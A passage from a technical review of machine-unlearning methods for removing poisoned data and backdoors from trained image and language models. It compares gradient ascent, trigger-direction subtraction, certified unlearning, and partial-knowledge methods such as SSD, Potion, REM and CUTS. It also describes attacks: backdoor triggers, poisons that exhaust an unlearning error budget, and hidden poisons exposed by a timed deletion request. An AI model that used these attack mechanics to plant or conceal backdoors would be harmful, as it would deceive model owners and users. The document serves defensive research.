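The clearest counterexample to the benchmark comes from experiments on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) implanted four backdoors in pretrained CLIP models by fine-tuning them on image-caption pairs, some of them poisoned. The triggers were a small patch, noise blended over the whole image, a subtle warping of the image, and BadCLIP, a patch that an attacker optimises for this type of model.

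To remove a backdoor, they first make it stronger. They train the poisoned model θ_b a little further on triggered examples with the attacker's wrong caption, which gives new parameters θ_s. The difference points in the direction of the backdoor, and they subtract a multiple of it:

θ_new = θ_b − α (θ_s − θ_b)

They choose α by trying several values on validation data. If the extra training were a single small gradient step, the method would be identical to gradient ascent. With more steps the two differ, because ascent keeps recomputing a gradient that can grow as the loss rises, while this method follows one fixed direction and the owner can decide afterwards how far to go.

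They compared this with ordinary gradient ascent and with fine-tuning on clean data. The first two methods used 1,500 triggered examples and the last used 100,000 clean ones. These are the attack success rates for the larger of their two main CLIP models:

| Trigger | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | Subtracting the trigger direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.93% | 58.04% | 0.00% | 0.14% |
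| Blended noise | 99.94% | 14.28% | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| Warping | 99.80% | 37.74% | 0.02% | 0.19% |
| BadCLIP | 99.97% | 93.31% | 0.02% | 0.14% |

Both methods that used triggered examples kept clean accuracy within about two points of the poisoned model's 75%. Clean fine-tuning lost three to six points and still left much of each backdoor in place.

One or two epochs of gradient ascent could match the subtraction method, but running it longer often sharply reduced clean accuracy.

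Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute their success to "weight disentanglement", meaning that a change of weights can alter the output for triggered images without changing the output for clean ones. The backdoor then lies in a direction along which the clean loss is nearly flat. This would explain why clean training left much of each backdoor in place, and why an owner who knows the direction can move the model back along it while barely reducing clean accuracy.

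These experiments also differ from the benchmark by removing a behaviour rather than the effect of particular training examples. Abdelraheem and colleagues made the 1,500 examples by adding the known trigger to other images instead of using the original poisons. In separate experiments with CLIP-based classifiers, they took the direction from a model poisoned on one dataset and subtracted it from a model poisoned on another with the same patch trigger. Attack success fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, although the second attacker had used a different target label.

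### The same network with a different result

Li and colleagues tested backdoor removal on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same model and dataset as in the benchmark. They put a four-by-four-pixel patch in the corner of 5,000 training images, relabelled those images as one class, and gave all 5,000 to each unlearning method.

They report that all but five of the methods they tried made the trigger ineffective while keeping accuracy high. The successful methods included SCRUB and SSD, neither of which had removed the poisons in the benchmark. One failed method left an attack success rate of 35%. A perfectly clean network would score about 10% on this measure, because a tenth of the test images really belong to the attacker's class. Another failed method made the network assign nearly every image to that class.

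Li and colleagues got less consistent results for flipped labels, where the attacker swaps the labels of pairs of classes and uses no trigger. With 2,500 poisons, several methods restored test accuracy, but the network still gave the poisons their flipped labels. One of these methods, which pushes small weights towards zero, offered the best compromise with 5,000 poisons. Two methods that worked against 2,500 flipped labels were among the five that failed against the patch. They used the settings from each method's original paper, so poor tuning for the task may explain some of these reversals.

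In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning as continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. The three tasks are learning from clean data, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. They then approximate the network by a linear model, so a small change Δθ in the parameters changes the output for an input x by ∇f(x) · Δθ.

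In this approximation, removal is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. Zhu and colleagues derive two conditions for coming close to this. The unlearning gradients should be parallel to the shift from the backdoor and orthogonal to the shift from clean learning. The first condition supports Pawelczyk and colleagues' conclusion that removal needs gradients from the poisons. The second can't hold completely if the backdoor uses the same features as the clean task.

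Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned networks on real backdoor examples and a small set of clean data, as a reference point for their own defence. They presumably gave the backdoor examples their true labels, which would avoid the main problem of gradient ascent because training towards the right answer has a natural stopping point. Across ten attacks on a ResNet-18, average attack success fell from 97.0% to 0.44%, while accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.4%.

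They then checked whether the backdoors were gone by fine-tuning the cleaned networks for a few epochs on data with a small number of poisons. A clean network resists this, but one with a remnant of the backdoor quickly relearns it. The attack success rate stayed below 1% for seven of the ten attacks, but it rose from 2.6% to 70.8% for Refool and from zero to 26.1% for another attack. Refool is one of the attacks for which the second condition fails, because their features overlap with those of the clean task.

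### Gradient ascent on summarisation models

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tried gradient ascent on nine language models fine-tuned to summarise documents. Their poisons were documents paired with summaries manipulated to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce social bias. The attacks had no trigger and affected the models' summaries in general.

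Thota and Nilizadeh took at most 50 small ascent steps and went back to an earlier version of the model if its score on clean data dropped below 95% of the original value. With 10% of the training data poisoned, ascent recovered an average of 85.3% of the lost behaviour, on a scale where they set retraining at 100%. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, fell by only 0.004.

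Unlearning by ascent also mostly reversed a side effect of the poisoning, which had made the models start copying sentences from the documents instead of rephrasing them.

The method worked from an incomplete list of suspected poisons. The detector typically found between 84% and 94% of them, so undetected poisons may account for some of the missing 15%. Another table in the paper gives a recovery of 90.5% at the same poisoning rate, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

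Thota and Nilizadeh describe their defence as needing four to six times less computation than retraining, but in their own comparison ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. They report a greater difference for larger models, with 8 minutes for ascent and several hours for retraining, although detection took about three hours before ascent began.

### What explains the difference

Model size can't be the main explanation. The patch and most of the ten attacks in Zhu and colleagues' study could be removed from a ResNet-18, the same network on which the benchmark's methods failed. Ascent removed most of the backdoors from the smaller CLIP model, but GPT-2, which is more than twice as large, kept its backdoor. In the CLIP experiments, size had opposite effects on different methods. After clean fine-tuning, the patch attack succeeded 14% of the time in the smaller model and 58% in the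 larger one. After ascent, the rates were 8% and 0%.

Pretraining doesn't explain the differences in results either, since GPT-2 was pretrained and the image networks in *MUBox* were not. Pretraining may still make removal easier within one family of models, as Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest.

The type of poison explains more. The successful removals mostly involved a fixed trigger and a wrong label, where gradient ascent on the poisons and training on clean data push the model in broadly the same direction. The benchmark's targeted poisons had correct labels, so the two conflict, which is consistent with the large loss of accuracy. Gaussian poisons share no common direction, so an owner would have to undo hundreds of small, unrelated changes.

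The exception is GPT-2, whose poisons did have a trigger and a wrong answer, possibly because its answer can be any of 50,257 tokens. Ascent makes "Disney" less likely but does not favor "positive" or "negative" over the other tokens. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Knowing when to stop probably matters too. An owner who knows the trigger can measure attack success after every change and stop once it reaches zero. The CLIP experiments in effect set the size of the correction this way, whereas the benchmark ran its methods for a set number of epochs. A better stopping rule might have improved some of the benchmark's results, since ascent on CLIP also ruined accuracy when it ran too long. Such a rule would not help against a targeted attack unless the owner knew which test image the attacker had chosen.

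The studies disagree partly because they measured success differently. None of the studies with good results tested for traces as subtle as those the Gaussian test detects, so the models they cleaned might have failed it. The Refool result shows that a model with an attack success rate near zero can still contain a backdoor that a little more training brings back. But the benchmark also measured attack success for targeted and backdoor poisons, so a stricter test doesn't fully explain the failures it found for them.

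Distance from the retrained parameters would be a poor substitute for these measures. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, three methods produced networks at the same normalised distance from the retrained network, 0.0208. One method hardly changed the original network, another preserved most of its accuracy, and the third reduced its accuracy by 11 points.

The GPT-2 experiment suggests that ordinary later training may not by itself remove a backdoor from a language model, since the backdoor remained after an epoch of clean fine-tuning on the same task. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards and the extra training was short, so the result is weak evidence about a large model that is trained further for a long time on many tasks.

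### Whether stronger poisons are harder to remove

The benchmark varied the number of poisons, from 750 to 1,250, but not the strength of individual poisons. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a fixed noise variance for each dataset, kept the same rules on input changes, and always aimed their indiscriminate poisons at parameters within a distance of 1 from the clean ones. Adding more poisons made the indiscriminate attack much more damaging, but accuracy after ten epochs of clean training differed by only one point. The results for Gaussian poisons hardly changed.

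One experiment in their appendix changes the strength of the noise as a side effect. They trained networks on images from 26 to 32 pixels across, and the Gaussian trace grew with image size. The noise had the same variance per number, so its total length also grew, from about 25 to 31. Because image size and noise length changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of stronger noise.

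In one test, Thota and Nilizadeh replaced their usual poisons with an even mix of poisons with high, medium and low estimated influence. Recovery was 89.2%, compared with 90.5% for the usual poisons. This suggests that recovery depends little on the poisons' strength, but the mix also made the poisons harder to detect, and influence estimates are unreliable for strong poisons.

A direct test would keep the number of poisons fixed, increase their removal shift in stages, and count the steps each method needs to come within a set distance of the retrained model. For clean training, the earlier curvature calculation predicts that the direction of a poison's shift matters more than its length.

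## Unlearning with guarantees, and poisons that raise its cost

A low attack success rate after unlearning shows only that the tested trigger rarely works. Certified unlearning instead provides a proof that no test can reliably distinguish the unlearned model from a reference model trained without the forget set. The guarantee therefore covers even triggers and target images that the model's owner doesn't know about.

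### What the certificate covers

An unlearning method is certified at level (ε, δ) if it provably meets the differential-privacy standard described at the start. For any set of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability under the reference, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with the two swapped. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, e^ε is about 1.65, so a trigger that works in 1% of reference models works in at most 1.65% of unlearned ones.

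*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses as its reference a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure, including its noise, whereas some other definitions use a plainly retrained model. If the noise ruins the unlearned model's accuracy, it ruins the reference model's too, and the certificate still holds. Even a method that discards the model and returns random parameters is certified with ε and δ both zero. A certificate is therefore of little use without figures for accuracy and computing time.

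### Noise in proportion to distance

The usual construction starts by moving the trained model towards the retrained one, for example by a Newton step or by further training on the retain set. A proof then bounds the remaining distance between the two by some number Δ. Finally, the method adds Gaussian noise to every parameter to hide a difference of that size. The classical formula for the standard deviation of the noise, valid for ε below 1, is

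σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84, so σ is about 9.7 times Δ. A distance bound Δ of 0.1 therefore requires noise of about 0.97 per parameter.

Every parameter gets noise because Δ limits the length of the difference but not its direction. The noise across d parameters forms a vector of length σ√d. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, hiding a difference of length 0.1 takes a noise vector of length 3,200.

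This scheme handles strong poisons poorly because their removal shift is large. If the shift left after the update is ten times as long, the noise has to be ten times as large. The owner can reduce the remaining shift by training longer on clean data before adding the noise, but this is very slow in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat.

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single unusual example can move the minimum of a strongly convex loss as far as an attacker likes. If the model is the average of 1,000 numbers, for example, raising one of them by a million raises the average by 1,000. Unlearning that starts from a model moved this far can take longer than retraining from scratch.

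Their remedy changes the original training so that, at every step and separately for each parameter, the algorithm drops the largest and smallest per-example gradient values and averages the rest. They prove that training then ends near the clean minimum, however extreme the poisons are. The remaining distance depends on the poisons' share of the data and the size of the clean examples' gradients at that minimum. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples, unlearning took up to ten times as long after ordinary training as after this robust training.

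The proof requires a strongly convex loss and a limited share of poisons. If the loss curves 1,000 times as much in its steepest direction as in its flattest, poisons can make up at most about 0.24% of the data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for models whose loss has very flat directions, and poisons can shift these models most easily.

### Poisons that use up the error budget

Some certified methods fix the noise in advance and limit the error instead. Guo and colleagues designed one for regularised linear models, in which the noise is a random term in the training objective. For each deletion, the method makes an update based on the influence function and adds a bound on the update's error to a running total. When the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the method retrains the model from scratch. Guo and colleagues found retraining to be about 1,000 times slower than an update.

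*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes an attack on this error budget. The attacker contributes slightly altered examples with unchanged labels and later asks for their deletion, aiming to make deletion require more computation rather than to cause wrong predictions. The error bound grows roughly with the square of the update's length, so an example that needs an update ten times longer uses up the budget about 100 times as fast.

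They tested the attack on logistic regression and counted how many deletions the fast method handled before it had to retrain:

| Dataset | Ordinary examples | Poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Digits 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.15 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 119 | 38.9 |
| Movement sensor data | 42.2 | 8.95 |

The poisons changed the accuracy of the initial models by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an owner who monitors accuracy would not notice them.

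If retraining takes as much compute as 1,000 fast updates, the average deletion in the task with two digits takes the compute of about 8.5 fast updates for ordinary examples and 110 for poisons. Deleting a poison therefore takes 13 times as much compute, though still much less than retraining every time. With less noise and weaker regularisation, the advantage over retraining disappeared completely, because each poison triggered retraining at once.

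The attack assumes that the attackers can both supply training data and demand its deletion, that they know what type of model the owner uses, and that the owner's unlearning method retrains when its error bound gets too high. They don't need the owner's training data. On MNIST, attackers who used similar data of their own got a retraining interval of 19.0 deletions, compared with 18.5 for attackers with full access.

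Owners can defend themselves with stronger regularisation. In the two-digit task, a tenfold increase raised the interval under attack from about 8 deletions to 512, but it lowered the clean model's accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%. An unlearning method that always takes the same number of steps can't be slowed down in this way, but Marchant and colleagues point out that it might fail to erase the poisons properly.

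### Poisons that a deletion request exposes

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a deletion request causes the harm. The training data contain poisons aimed at one test image and other examples that cancel their effect, so the trained model classifies the image correctly. The attacker then asks for the cancelling examples to be deleted. The poisons remain, and the updated model misclassifies the image. The attacker can choose when to make the request, for instance just before an election.

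Both groups of images have correct labels and barely visible changes. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, each group was 0.6% of the size of the clean data. When the poisons worked alone, the cancelling examples hid them at least 70% of the time in four types of network, including ResNet-18, and about 30% of the time in two others. Accuracy hardly changed at any stage. On two sets of larger photographs, the poisons worked in only 25% to 50% of trials, and the cancelling examples hid 50% to 100% of those that worked. These percentages are rough because Di and colleagues typically ran between three and ten trials. But an attacker can test the attack privately and use only a version that works.

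Better unlearning does not help, because the unlearned model is supposed to match one trained on the remaining data, and the remaining data contain the poison. Di and colleagues carried out most of the deletions by retraining from scratch, which is already exact. A certificate even guarantees the attack a minimum success rate. Suppose the exposed poison works in 90% of reference models. With ε = 0.5, the inequality with the models swapped implies that it also works in at least about 55% of unlearned ones.

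The attack also shows that a model can look harmless even when its poisons have a large effect on the parameters, because the cancelling examples offset nearly all of that effect. Removing only the cancelling examples may move the parameters a long way, and a certified method would then need a lot of noise or computation to carry out the attacker's deletion request.

### Fitting the noise to the data

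Worst-case bounds usually require far more noise than a particular deletion needs. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) reduces the noise by basing it on the retained data. Differential privacy must hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets, so it needs enough noise for the worst possible dataset. Certified unlearning compares two models with the same retain set, so the amount of noise can depend on that set. The paper defines "retain sensitivity" as the largest change that any permitted forget set could make to the result, given the actual retain set.

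For a model at the minimum of a strongly convex loss, they bound this distance by

mL / (nλ_R)

where m is the number of deleted examples, n the number of retained ones, L a cap on the norm of any per-example gradient, and λ_R the lowest curvature of the retain loss in any direction. The worst-case bound has λ, the curvature that the regulariser guarantees for every dataset, in place of λ_R. For 250 deleted and 50,000 retained examples, with gradients of norm at most 1 and the earlier values of ε and δ, the bound gives:

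| Lowest clean curvature λ_R | Distance bound | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 480 |

These figures are for adding noise to the trained model without updating it first. With a Newton step, the advantage over the worst-case bound grows to (λ_R/λ)³, so a retain set with ten times the guaranteed curvature needs a thousandth of the noise that the bound requires.

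Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on MNIST images compressed to between 15 and 50 numbers each. With weak regularisation, accuracy could come close to that of retraining when the noise was based on retain sensitivity, while worst-case noise often left the classifier little better than random guessing.

The compression matters because it removes directions in which the data hardly vary. If a model has a weight for a trigger that never occurs in the clean data, only the regulariser adds curvature along that weight, so λ_R equals λ and the new bound is no better than the worst-case one. Rare-trigger backdoors would therefore be a bad case for this approach.

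The noise can also depend on which examples are removed. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) add up the norms of the gradients that an example produced during training, giving older gradients less weight if the loss is strongly convex. For smooth convex losses and training without randomness, they prove that noise proportional to this sum is enough to certify unlearning. On an image dataset, the noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold between examples.

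For a group of deleted examples, the method sets the noise using the norm of the summed gradients at each step. For 250 gradients of norm 1, the norm of the sum is 250 if they are aligned and about 16 if they are unrelated, so aligned poisons need roughly 16 times as much noise. Fitting the noise to the request reduces the amount needed for ordinary deletions, but strong poisons still need a lot.

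### When removal is easy

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove that removal is easy if the retrained model predicts the deleted data well. For convex losses with a squared penalty on the weights, their bound is

distance between trained and retrained model ≤ (γ/μ) · π

Here γ is the deleted share of the data and μ is the strength of the penalty. The "prediction error" π is the norm of the deleted data's average gradient at the retrained model, including the penalty's gradient.

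The proof starts at the retrained model, where the gradients of the retained-data loss and the penalty sum to zero. The gradient of the full training loss there therefore comes only from the deleted data and has norm γπ. Since the full loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, its minimum is at most γπ/μ from the retrained model.

Mislabelled poisons have a large π. Suppose the loss is again logistic, the inputs have length 1, and the retrained model classifies ordinary images correctly with a margin of 8. An ordinary deleted image then has a gradient of length 0.0003. A mislabelled one has a margin of −8 and a gradient of length almost 1, about 3,000 times as long. Suppose also that the deleted images make up 1% of the data and all have the same gradient, and that μ is 0.01. Ignoring the penalty's small contribution, the distance bound is 0.0003 if they are all ordinary and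 1 if they are all mislabelled. The classical formula then gives noise of 0.003 and 9.7, respectively.

The bound is only an upper limit, so this does not prove that mislabelled poisons are always hard to remove. In the first regression example, the mislabelled point had the largest gradient, but removing it hardly moved the line. Unrelated gradients from mislabelled images also partly cancel in the average, much more than the gradients from a backdoor's poisons do.

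A retrained network will often classify clean-label poisons correctly and confidently, which makes π small. In a convex model, a small π would prove that the poisons had not moved the parameters far, but the proof fails for deep networks because training can reach different minima with and without the poisons. A small π is therefore no evidence that a deep network is free of clean-label poisoning.

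Doikov and Koloskova also prove that, for linear models, a regularised Newton method reaches the retrained model in far fewer steps than gradient descent, even when it starts far from that model. Each Newton step requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models.

### What the guarantees cost in deep networks

Most unlearning theory covers convex losses and models with few parameters, as the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes. Koloskova and colleagues were able to certify neural networks without any assumption about the loss. Their main method first shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most C₀, so that any two models are at most 2C₀ apart. It then trains on the retain set, caps every gradient at length C₁ and adds noise at each step. The cap limits how far apart a step can push two models, whatever the loss looks like. With learning rate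 η, no weight decay and the best number of steps, C₀/(ηC₁), the noise at each step has a variance of

36 η C₀ C₁ ln(1/δ) / ε²

This formula doesn't depend on the deleted examples, so unlearning a strong poison takes no more noise than unlearning a weak one. But the owner has to add enough noise for the worst case at every deletion.

Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a network with about 20,000 parameters, at ε = 1. The noise destroyed the network's accuracy within a few dozen steps, and ordinary training on the retain set then restored it. The table gives the total number of epochs to reach each accuracy:

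| Test accuracy | Retraining | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

They also put a new three-layer classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18 and unlearned only the new layers. Certified unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% less computation than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole model only because pretraining did not use the deleted data.

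The settings Koloskova and colleagues report for one run cast doubt on their interpretation of the fast recovery as a sign that useful information survives the noise. In that run, weight decay halved every parameter at each of 30 steps, which shrinks the original values about a billionfold, while each step added noise of 0.25 per parameter. Almost nothing of the original network could have survived, so the head start over retraining may have come from the new starting point the procedure created.

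*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical argument. It starts from the fact that this certificate holds for any two starting models, so one of them can be a network with random parameters. After the procedure, nobody can reliably tell which model the owner started from. If the trained network recovers its accuracy quickly, the random one must do nearly as well, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. A worst-case certificate of this kind therefore can't preserve accuracy and also be faster than the fastest possible retraining.

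In their test of the method, the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further training steps. Their new method makes two changes. It divides the parameter space into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, then finishes with ordinary training. It also replaces the worst-case distance between the trained and retrained models with an estimate of the actual distance. When they removed one whole class from CIFAR-10, the new method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

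This is a much better trade-off, but the certificate now holds only if the estimated distance is large enough. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, with random images or whole classes removed, and they advise recalibrating if the type of deletion changes substantially. Strong poisons can move a model much further than such deletions do, so noise calibrated on ordinary data may be too weak to hide the shift caused by removing them. The owner would have to retrain without the poisons to measure the right distance.

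## Removal when only some of the poison has been found

An owner who discovers poisoning after training will rarely find every poison. They may have inspected only a random sample of the data, or received a tip-off about one of its sources. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem corrective unlearning. The owner knows only some of the poisons but wants to undo the harm from all of them.

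### Why retraining stops being the standard

Retraining without the known poisons still trains on the unknown ones. The linear backdoor model from earlier has 500 poisons among 50,000 examples, a trigger of strength 3, and a clean variance of 0.0001 along the trigger direction. The trigger flips an input's class if it adds more than 1 to the output, and with all 500 poisons in the training set it adds 1.998. If the owner finds 400 of them and retrains without them, the trigger still adds 1.989. With 10 poisons left it adds 1.89, and with one left 1.29, if training runs for long enough.

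When only some of the poison has been found, exact unlearning of the known poisons is easy but useless. Retraining without them produces almost the same model as the poisoned one, so leaving the poisoned model unchanged gives nearly the same result.

Goel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately on the inputs that the attack affects, such as new images with the trigger, and on all other inputs. The ideal is a model trained without any of the poisons, as in the wider sense of unlearning that Triantafillou and colleagues defined. Researchers can train that model because they planted the poisons themselves, but an owner who has found only some of the poisons can't.

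*Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of methods for correcting mislabelled data, still uses the older standard of a model retrained without the samples that a filter has flagged. This standard is easier to defend for random labelling errors, because an error that the filter misses does little harm beyond that one example.

### The first experiments

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of manipulation. In the first, they added a small white patch to 1% of the training images as a backdoor trigger. In the second, they confused two classes, such as cats and dogs, by giving half the images of each class the other class's label. They then gave the unlearning methods between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images, chosen at random.

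Retraining did not help against the backdoor when the owner knew less than 80% of the poisons, and even knowing 80% was not enough to remove the effect. On CIFAR-10, knowing 80% leaves 100 undiscovered poisons among almost 50,000 images. Further training on the remaining data also did poorly because those poisons were still in it.

With swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the owner found more of them. If half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs "cat", the labels give no information about which animal is which. Once the owner has removed half of the wrong labels, a third of all the remaining labels are wrong, and after the owner has removed 80% of the wrong labels, a sixth are.

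Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisons were known. It shrinks weights without further training, so the missed poisons cannot restore the trigger. They do affect the importance scores, which are averaged over the whole training set, but only slightly, because they make up 450 of its 50,000 images. SSD took 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. However, it reduced accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did not repair any of the damage from the swapped labels.

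### What a few poisons reveal about the rest

All the poisons in a backdoor attack teach the network the same association between the trigger and the attacker's label, so any reasonable sample of them should reveal the weights that carry it. Goel and colleagues checked this by dividing each weight's importance for the known poisons by its importance for the remaining data. A few weights had ratios of around 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels.

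Random labelling errors share no such pattern. A network can fit them only by memorising each one separately, so identifying the weights that store 50 known errors does little to locate those that store the other 450.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, call the similarity of the corrupted examples to one another "regularity". They point out that it also explains why retraining fails so abruptly on backdoors. A few missed poisons are enough to teach the network to respond to the trigger in every image that carries it.

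Even when the poisoned examples share a pattern, a small sample may not be enough. Goel and colleagues cite results from learning theory which imply that finding the remaining manipulated data can be impossible if the known set is small, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is subtle. Triantafillou and colleagues add that an incomplete set of examples does not uniquely determine the behaviour to remove. For instance, if the owner has one image with a white patch in the lower right corner, they cannot tell from it whether the attacker also used the other corners.

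### Using the known poisons to decide when to stop

SSD needs a threshold for which weights to shrink, and an owner who has found only some of the poison has no obvious way to choose it. Accuracy on the remaining data is misleading because it falls when unlearning succeeds. That data includes the missed poisons, which still have the attacker's labels, and a repaired model no longer predicts those labels. Changing the model's prediction on every known poison is also the wrong goal, because about a tenth of them really belong to the attacker's class and only a damaged model would misclassify those.

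Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, use the known poisons as a proxy for the unknown ones:

1. Compute each weight's importance once for the known poisons and once for the whole training set.
2. Shrink a small fraction of the weights, starting with those that matter most to the poisons relative to the rest.
3. Measure how many known poisons still get the attacker's label.
4. If the figure is still above 20% of its original value, go back to the original model and shrink a slightly larger fraction.

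The search relies on the observation that the trigger stops working fairly suddenly, before serious damage to accuracy begins. The limit of 20% allows for images whose poisoned label happens to be correct. Limits below about 10% damaged the model, and limits above 50% stopped the search before the trigger was gone.

Potion also changes how SSD estimates each weight's importance. It measures how much the weight affects the length of the network's output vector, which requires no labels. An earlier variant used the squared length, which multiplies each example's gradient by twice the output's length. Examples with large outputs then dominate, and the resulting extreme values can make the method shrink the wrong weights.

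The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisons, of which 10% to 100% are known. "Healed" is how often the model gives triggered images their correct class, as a percentage of the rate for a model retrained without any poisons.

| Method | Healed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | – |
| Retraining without the known poisons | 40.7% | 0.0 |
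| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 |

Retraining's average includes the runs in which every poison was known, where it healed practically everything. Without those runs, its average would be about 34%. Potion healed 94.5% when every poison was known, so it gains almost nothing from a complete list. Retraining is the better choice for an owner who has a complete list and the resources to retrain.

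With a single known poison, Potion still healed 68% on average, while SSD had no effect. Results for other triggers varied more. On a vision transformer trained to recognise ten kinds of object, a faint sine wave across the whole image was the hardest trigger to remove. Potion healed 81% when at least a tenth of the poisons were known and 24% when only one was. A patch that appeared in a random corner was easy to remove with many examples, but no method had any effect with only one. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this ambiguity.

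### Diverting the poisons that nobody found

Because SSD and Potion never train on the remaining data, they can't repair the damage they do. REM tries to get the benefit of that training without the harm. It works in four steps:

1. Add new, randomly initialised channels to the network.
2. Weaken the corruption in the original part, using only the known corrupted examples. For this, REM uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent.
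3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the known corrupted examples with their wrong labels. Every example passes through the whole original part but only a selection of the new channels. Ordinary examples each get a random selection, and all known corrupted examples get the same one. NPO continues on the original part.
4. Discard the new channels.

The shared selection is meant to carry the corruption. The owner can't assign the missed poisons to it, but the random selections those poisons receive presumably overlap with it. If the overlapping channels already produce the attacker's label when the trigger is present, training pushes the original part less strongly to learn that response again.

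In a backdoor test where half the poisons were known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five epochs of REM, it did so for about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing.

Schoepf and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images and compared removal methods on random label errors, swapped labels and a backdoor. They tested ten different values for the share of corrupted images that had been identified. The combined score is test accuracy times the share of corrupted images healed, calculated for each run and then averaged.

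| Method | Healed | Test accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| Retraining without the known examples | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |

Potion does badly on random errors because it looks for a small set of responsible weights, and random errors have no such set. It keeps shrinking weights until the network is ruined. Gradient ascent did better on average than many newer methods, although it was poor at removing unrelated errors.

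The comparison by Schoepf and colleagues suggests that much of REM's gain over NPO doesn't depend on the redirection, though they call it essential. A version without redirection, which trained on the remaining data while continuing NPO, averaged 69.8, 13 points better than NPO alone and less than 4 points worse than full REM. Redirection may make a larger difference for backdoors, since the average also covers random errors, where missed examples do less harm.

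### Working without the training data

An owner may no longer have the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, November 2025) addresses this case with a method called CUTS, which replaces the known poisons with imitations. These are images that the model has not trained on, corrupted in the same way as the training data. As Abdelraheem and colleagues did with CLIP, CUTS trains the model further on such images and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change. For backdoors, it uses the smallest multiple that reduces attack success on the imitations to 1% or less.

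CUTS doesn't need any of the original poisons, but the owner has to know the trigger well enough to reproduce it. This is a different kind of partial knowledge from having a list of suspicious files.

Mozafari and colleagues compared CUTS with Potion, and gave Potion the imitations too. They tested both methods on two networks, one built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, and the other a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. After unlearning, the trigger worked less than 2% of the time in every case. The table shows the resulting test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

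| Network | Poisoned share | Before | Potion | CUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 2% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| DINOv3 | 10% | 98.7% | 27.1% | 98.4% |
| DINOv3 | 20% | 98.5% | 10.1% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 2% | 90.3% | 85.9% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 89.9% | 84.8% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.1% |

CUTS was clearly better on the pretrained network when there were many poisons, and Potion was better on the network trained from scratch. The comparison may be unfair to Potion, because Mozafari and colleagues ran it until attack success fell below 1%, whereas its designers stop at 20% of the original rate. Mozafari and colleagues attribute CUTS's weakness on the ResNet to the network's lack of pretraining, since they think weight disentanglement comes from pretraining.

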